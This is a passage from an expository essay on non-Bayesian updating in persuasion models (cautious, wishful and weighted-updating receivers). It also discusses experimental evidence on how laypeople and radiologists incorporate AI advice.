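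Caution is a common departure from Bayesian updating. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) considers receivers who move only part of the way from their prior to the Bayesian posterior. If the judge moves halfway, reaching 50% in one step takes evidence that would move a Bayesian to 70%, so the prosecutor can obtain a conviction at most 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the time. Caution limits convictions from a single investigation, but it also lets the prosecutor gain from a second. When the best single investigation clears a defendant, it proves innocence, yet the judge moves only from 30% to 15%. The prosecutor can then run a second investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3.1% of innocent ones. If it incriminates this defendant, a Bayesian who started at 15% would move to 85%, so the judge moves to 50% and convicts. This raises the overall conviction rate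 to 44.6%.

A second investigation could not help the source against a Bayesian, because a single investigation can always produce the same distribution of posteriors as two. Azrieli and Das prove that repeated persuasion always helps against cautious receivers of this kind when there are two actions and the source's preferences do not depend on the state. These receivers pass the averaging test for any single message, but after the first message they and the source disagree about the state, and the source can exploit the disagreement.

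Kobayashi (2026) shows in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that, under mild conditions, the receivers immune to such timing are those whose updating is "divisible": they reach the same posterior whether they process several signals together or one at a time. Updating that gives too little weight to the prior is not divisible. For example, suppose the judge takes the square root of the prior odds before multiplying by the strength of the evidence. A single investigation can then produce a conviction 76% of the time. If the prosecutor first presents an empty report, the judge applies the square root an extra time, and the judge's belief in guilt rises from 30% to 40% without any new information. An investigation after that can raise the conviction rate to 87%. Updating that consistently exaggerates or understates the strength of evidence is still divisible if it gives the prior its proper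 weight.

Kobayashi's theorem concerns distorted Bayesian updating, but timing also matters for claims about probabilities. In the first rain example, the receiver gave the first town an 80% chance of rain if its forecast came last and 63% if it came first. A source who wants the receiver to expect rain there should therefore give that forecast last, unless the receiver remembers both forecasts and applies them together.

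In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) apply minimum-distance updating to persuasion. Their receiver minimizes a distorted divergence over combinations of states and signals, which is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with separate distortions of the prior and the signal probabilities. They find that distorting the signal probabilities can change the general form of the source's best strategy, but distorting the prior does not.

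In one of their examples, three states have prior probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, and acting is worth 1, −1/2 and −1 to the receiver, who gets zero from not acting. If the receiver is Bayesian, the source recommends acting every time in the first state, two thirds of the time in the second and never in the third, so the receiver acts 43% of the time. If the receiver squares the signal probabilities, the source should also recommend acting one third of the time in the third state, and the receiver then acts 57% of the time. A receiver who squares treats a one-in-three chance of a bad recommendation as one in nine, so the source gains by spreading bad recommendations across several states.

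*Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (Augias and Barreto, 2022) uses the divergence as a psychological penalty. The receiver knows the Bayesian posterior μ but prefers pleasant beliefs, and chooses a belief η that maximizes the expected payoff minus D(η||μ)/ρ, where ρ measures how wishful the receiver is. As with the earlier penalties, the best belief for a given action is proportional to μ(s) exp(ρu(s)), where u(s) is the action's payoff in state s.

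Suppose a bet pays 1 if some state holds and −1 if it does not, and the receiver can decline it for a payoff of zero. A Bayesian accepts once the probability of the state reaches 0.5. With ρ = 0.5, the wishful receiver accepts once the Bayesian posterior reaches 0.378. Starting from a prior of 0.3, a source can get the wishful receiver to accept 79% of the time, compared with 60% for a Bayesian. Suppose instead that the source wants the receiver to take a precaution that guarantees zero, while doing nothing pays −1 if the state holds and 1 if it does not. The wishful receiver takes the precaution only once the Bayesian posterior reaches 0.622, so the source succeeds at most 48% of the time. Augias and Barreto suggest that this may be why campaigns for preventive health care often have little effect, while people selling risky investments find willing buyers.

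### Is full acceptance only for trusted sources?

Dominiak and colleagues have a simple reply to the prosecutor case. They meant full acceptance only for trusted sources, so a judge who knows what the prosecutor wants should not accept "at least 50%".

That is a good answer to false claims, but it doesn't cover every case in this section. The Monty Hall host never lies, but a contestant who trusts the host completely can still go wrong by using only what the host says. The officer who manipulates Judy also tells the truth. A receiver therefore has to trust how the source chooses what to say, as well as its accuracy.

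Deciding whom to trust also requires some of the information about the reporting process that the rule was meant to avoid needing. A judge who accepts the prosecutor's claim and raises the probability of guilt from 30% to 50% behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the prosecutor is 7/3 times as likely to make that claim about a guilty defendant as about an innocent one. If the judge had started at 10%, accepting the same claim would require a factor of 9. A receiver can reasonably accept the claim if the source's record supports such a factor. But a receiver who can assess this already has a rough estimate of the reporting process, and can use it to condition on the claim.

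## How far to move toward a source that is only partly trusted

A receiver who follows the minimum-divergence rule accepts the source's claim completely. For sources that deserve less trust, Dominiak and colleagues propose weighted updating. The receiver finds q*, the closest distribution that the claim allows, and moves only part of the way toward it:

posterior = wμ + (1 − w)q*.

The weight w is the share that stays on the prior, so it is 0 for a receiver who accepts the claim in full and 1 for one who ignores it. Suppose a receiver thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3, and a source says it is 0.8. The claim allows only one distribution, so a receiver with w = 0.5 moves halfway to it, to 0.55.

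With the same weight, the patient who hears "80%" moves halfway from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.48, 0.32), ending at (0.35, 0.39, 0.26). Partial improvement is still one and a half times as likely as complete improvement, so the patient's beliefs are the same as if they had fully accepted a claim of 65%. If the prior already fits the claim, q* is the prior and the receiver's beliefs don't change, whatever the weight.

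Dominiak and colleagues derive the formula by replacing Compliance, the axiom that a receiver adopts an exact claim whole, with three weaker conditions:

- The response to an average of two exact claims is the average of the responses to each.
- The receiver's new probability for an event depends only on the probability the source gives that event, and never falls as the source's figure rises.
- An exact claim that leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged must be identical to the prior.

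The first two conditions imply that the new probability of state s after an exact claim π has the form a_s + bπ(s). The coefficient b is the same for every state because the new probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the source claims. The third condition makes a_s equal to (1 − b)μ(s), so w is 1 − b. The weight is therefore the same for every claim, however surprising.

Moving only part of the way does not fix the coherence problems of the underlying rule. With the spinner and w = 0.5, the posterior-weighted rule still lowers the probability of a 2, to 30.1%, after a claimed average of 2.5. The receiver can still predict that this probability will fall after any informative announcement.

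### What the weight would have to be

A Bayesian must know how much of the source's evidence the receiver already has before saying how far the receiver should move. Suppose the evidence they share would alone give odds of c for rain, and each also has private evidence that is independent of the other's, conditional on whether it rains. If the receiver's odds are r and the source's are s, the odds given all the evidence are rs/c. Dividing by c avoids counting the shared evidence twice. In the rain example, r is 3/7 and s is 4.

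| What the receiver and the source share | Shared odds, c | Bayesian posterior | Matching w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a starting point of 50% | 1 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| All of the receiver's evidence | 3/7 | 0.80 | 0 |
| All of the source's evidence | 4 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Only a starting point of 20% | 1/4 | 0.87 | none |
| Only a starting point of 90% | 9 | 0.16 | none |

The first row is the case where Upco, the shortcut of multiplying odds, is correct. In the second row, the source knows everything the receiver knows and more, so the receiver should adopt the source's figure.

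In the last two rows, the posterior should fall outside the range between the two opinions. If it rains on 20% of days, both people have seen signs of rain, and their combined evidence supports a higher figure than either has alone. If it rains on 90% of days, both have seen signs of dry weather, so the receiver should become less confident of rain on hearing "80%", even though 80% is well above the receiver's own figure. An average with w between 0 and 1 cannot produce either result, because it always lies between the two opinions.

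Even when the shared evidence stays the same, the right weight depends on the prior. Suppose the source and receiver share only a starting point of 50%, and the receiver's own evidence has lowered its estimate of the chance of rain to 1%. Hearing "80%" from the source should raise that estimate to about 4%. The weight of 0.34 that was right for a prior of 30% would raise it to 53%.

Setting 1 − w to the probability that the source knows the truth can give the wrong posterior. Suppose a source knows the truth half the time and otherwise tosses a coin, and it says that a patient has a certain disease. If the prior is 50%, the posterior should be 75%, which is what w = 0.5 gives. If the prior is 1%, the posterior should be only 2.9%, but w = 0.5 gives 50.5%. A surprising report is more likely to have come from the coin, so it should lower the receiver's trust in the source, but a fixed weight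 keeps that trust constant. A source that knows the weight and has something to gain could also offset it by exaggerating.

Repeated claims are another difficulty. If three sources in turn say "80%", a receiver with w = 0.5 moves from 30% to 55%, 67.5% and then 73.75%, and more sources saying the same would never take the receiver above 80%. A Bayesian who also began at 30% would move to 63%, 87% and then 96% if the sources had each started from 50% and had independent evidence. If the second and third sources were only repeating the first, the Bayesian would stay at 63%.

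A fixed weight is easier to defend for estimates of a quantity. If two people measure a distance independently, with bell-curve errors of known typical size, the best combined estimate is an average whose weights don't depend on the measurements. Probabilities don't work this way, because each one summarizes evidence for and against a statement, and that evidence can accumulate.

### Targets that do not depend on the prior

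*Learning from a Black Box* (Ke, Wu and Zhao, 2022) studies a receiver who gets recommendations from an opaque algorithm, such as an app that suggests restaurants. The claim set contains every belief under which the recommended option is the best on the menu. Under the paper's contraction rule, the receiver chooses one representative belief from this set and takes a weighted average of it and the prior. The representative belief and the weight can depend on the recommendation but not on the prior.

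For exact claims, the contraction rule differs from weighted updating only in letting the weight vary from claim to claim. For vaguer claims, the two rules can give different results even with the same weight. Suppose the source says "rain is more likely than not", both rules give the prior a weight of 0.5, and the contraction rule uses 75% as the representative belief.

| Prior | Weighted updating | Contraction rule |
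|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82.5% |

Under the contraction rule, a receiver who was already confident of rain becomes less confident on hearing that rain is likely. That is reasonable if the source could have said "almost certain" and would have done so with better evidence. It is much less reasonable if the source can say only "more likely" or "less likely".

The contraction rule also conflicts with Jeffrey's rule. If the representative belief for "80% improve" is (0.2, 0.48, 0.32), the contraction rule moves every patient's beliefs toward a 3:2 ratio of partial to complete improvement, even if the patient had good reason to think complete improvement four times as likely as partial.

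But letting the weight depend on the claim has an advantage. Ke and colleagues point out that a recommendation of one restaurant out of three may deserve more trust than a recommendation of the same restaurant out of two, even if both allow the same beliefs, because the first rules out more alternatives.

They derive the rule for three or more states from two requirements. First, if one receiver is less confident than another that option a beats option b, she must still be less confident after both hear the same recommendation. Second, a receiver who keeps hearing one recommendation from independent algorithms of similar quality must accept it in the long run. The first requirement implies that, for each recommendation, the difference between two receivers' posteriors is a fixed multiple of the difference between their priors, because otherwise their order would reverse for some pair of options.

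Bayesian updating can violate the second requirement. Suppose one option pays 1 if a company succeeds, another pays 1 if it fails, and a safe option pays 0.6 either way. The safe option is best when the chance of success is between 40% and 60%. If independent algorithms keep recommending it, a Bayesian's probability of success goes to 0 or 1, or stays at the prior if the recommendation is equally likely whether the company succeeds or fails. It never settles between 40% and 60% unless it started there. Ke and colleagues count this against Bayesian updating for opaque sources, but the Bayesian answer can be right. If a hundred advisers each looked separately and recommended the safe option because they found nothing, someone with good evidence of success has little reason to lower their probability to 60%.

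The contraction rule also overreacts to whatever the receiver heard last. If two opposite recommendations alternate, with representative beliefs of 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.5, the receiver's probability ends up alternating between 1/3 and 2/3. In the published 2024 version, Ke and colleagues stress that the rule can also reinforce disagreement. In an example based on the 2022 draft, two people hear the same alternating recommendations, but each keeps a weight of 0.3 on current beliefs after congenial advice and 0.7 after uncongenial advice. In the long run, one person's probability never falls below 62% and the other's never rises above 38%. By contrast, under weighted updating, alternating claims of "more likely than not" and "less likely than not" move any receiver's probability toward 50% and then have no further effect.

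### How people respond to an AI's advice

Kovach and colleagues also compared these rules in their experiment with photographs. Each participant judged up to 160 faces, which produced 60,252 pairs of answers, one given before the AI's message and one after. One randomly chosen answer determined the chance of a $6 bonus.

Participants mostly did not move when the advice agreed with their prior, so the cases where it contradicted their prior are more informative. The table compares the average movement toward the advice, in percentage points, with two predictions. The Bayesian prediction uses the AI's actual error rates and assumes that its errors were independent of the participant's.

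| First answer | AI's message | Participants | Weighted updating, w = 0.44 | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | 29 | 27 | 4 |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| 50–60% | Under 21 | 8 | 3 | 32 |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | 20 | 27 | 7 |

For the two middle rows, the predictions start from 45% and 55%. Participants moved most when they had been nearly certain of the opposite answer, whereas a Bayesian moves most when undecided. The median time for a first answer was only four seconds, so participants may have taken the contradiction as a sign that they had made a mistake and looked again. A Bayesian who allowed for such mistakes would also move further from an extreme answer.

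Kovach and colleagues score each model by the share of predictable variation it explains. A model scores 0% if it predicts no better than assuming that nobody changes their answer, and 100% if it predicts as well as possible from the first answer and the message. Weighted updating scores 91.4% with one adjustable number, w, the contraction rule scores 90.9% with four, and a quasi-Bayesian model scores 42.0% with three. The quasi-Bayesian model raises the prior and the AI's error rates to adjustable powers before applying Bayes' rule, and adds a possible bias toward one answer. The distorted divergence that Dominiak and colleagues applied to persuasion can also model a cautious receiver, so a weight on the prior is not the only way to do so.

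These scores exaggerate the gap between the two models in predicting one person's answer. On data not used for fitting, the typical error (root mean squared error) is about 18 percentage points for weighted updating and 20 for the quasi-Bayesian model. Most of the remaining error is variation that no rule based on the first answer and the message could predict.

Participants also changed their answers more abruptly than the smooth averages suggest. They changed 21.4% of their answers, by about 36 points on average when they did. The AI's message disagreed with the first answer in about 37.5% of cases, so at least about two fifths of the contradicted answers must have stayed the same. Someone with a fixed weight below 1 would have moved every time. The average weight of 0.44 therefore seems to come partly from people ignoring the AI on some photographs and making large changes on others.

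If "More likely Over 21" means a probability of at least 50%, a participant who started below 50% would move toward 50% but never past it. Yet the share of answers on the correct side rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after the advice, so some participants did change sides. The version that lets people take the message to mean a higher probability can account for this, and it explains 95.3% of the predictable variation.

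No single rule describes everyone. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the models to each participant separately, the quasi-Bayesian model predicted best for 37.7% of them, the contraction rule for 34.5% and weighted updating for 27.9%. When the models used each participant's own thresholds for what the messages mean, weighted updating did better than the quasi-Bayesian model for 62.3% of participants.

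The fitted weights seem to reflect trust. Participants who rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher gave its advice about 3.4 percentage points more weight, and those who were ten points more confident in their own first answers gave it about 2.8 points less. Most participants probably gave the advice too little weight, since the AI was correct on 76% of the photographs and 91% of participants were less accurate than that in their final answers.

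### Advice that gives an exact probability

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied professional radiologists who received an AI's predictions, such as a probability of pneumonia. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

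Dividing by c prevents the second error. Suppose a radiologist and an AI both start at 50%, see the same signs in the same image and arrive at 70%. The right answer is still 70%, but someone who treats the two opinions as independent would go to 84%. Giving the AI's figure less weight would partly correct this, but it would also waste the AI's evidence when it had detected something the radiologist had missed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless training or design can correct these errors, it is best to assign most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance.

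In an early version of that study, a quasi-Bayesian model that treats the two sources as independent predicted the radiologists' answers better than 11 alternatives. This result doesn't contradict the ranking by Kovach and colleagues, because they know of no earlier study that applied weighted updating or the contraction rule to data. When they reanalyzed the radiologists' answers, they found suggestive evidence of the pattern they had seen in their own experiment, with larger changes when confident advice contradicted an extreme first opinion.

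It may not matter much whether the advice comes from a machine. Kovach and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou. Laypeople received exact advice in four tasks, with the same advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI, and they updated similarly under both labels. Dominiak and colleagues consider the answers of both the laypeople and the radiologists largely consistent with weighted updating, which predicts that the posterior is a straight-line function of the prior when the advice is exact.

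Long before these systems existed, researchers had found that people underuse advice. In 1995 Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced the "judge-advisor" design, in which a judge forms an opinion, hears an adviser's and then decides. Experiments with this design have repeatedly found that judges stay too close to their first opinion. The judges usually estimate a distance, an age or a count, so the experiments give little guidance on how people revise probabilities.

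### Which divergence do people use?

None of these experiments can show whether people minimize the KL divergence in either direction. The photograph experiment has only two states, over 21 and under 21, so the nearest allowed probability is the same under every f-divergence and even under straight-line distance. Exact advice is even less informative, because the claim set has only one member and there is nothing to minimize. The evidence does support the idea that people tend to keep their beliefs when a claim fits them and move part of the way toward the claim when it does not.

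To find out, an experimenter would need at least three states and a claim that compares two of them. The die example would be a poor choice because the two directions give answers less than two percentage points apart, and people's answers vary far more than that. The forecast that snow is at least as likely as rain would work better if the receiver had considered snow almost impossible. Even with w = 0.5, the probability of dry weather would then be 50% under the prior-weighted rule and about 73% under the posterior-weighted rule.

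Such an experiment could show which answer people ought to give only if the experimenter also controlled how the forecaster chose what to say, and checked which answers were closest to the Bayesian posterior for that process.
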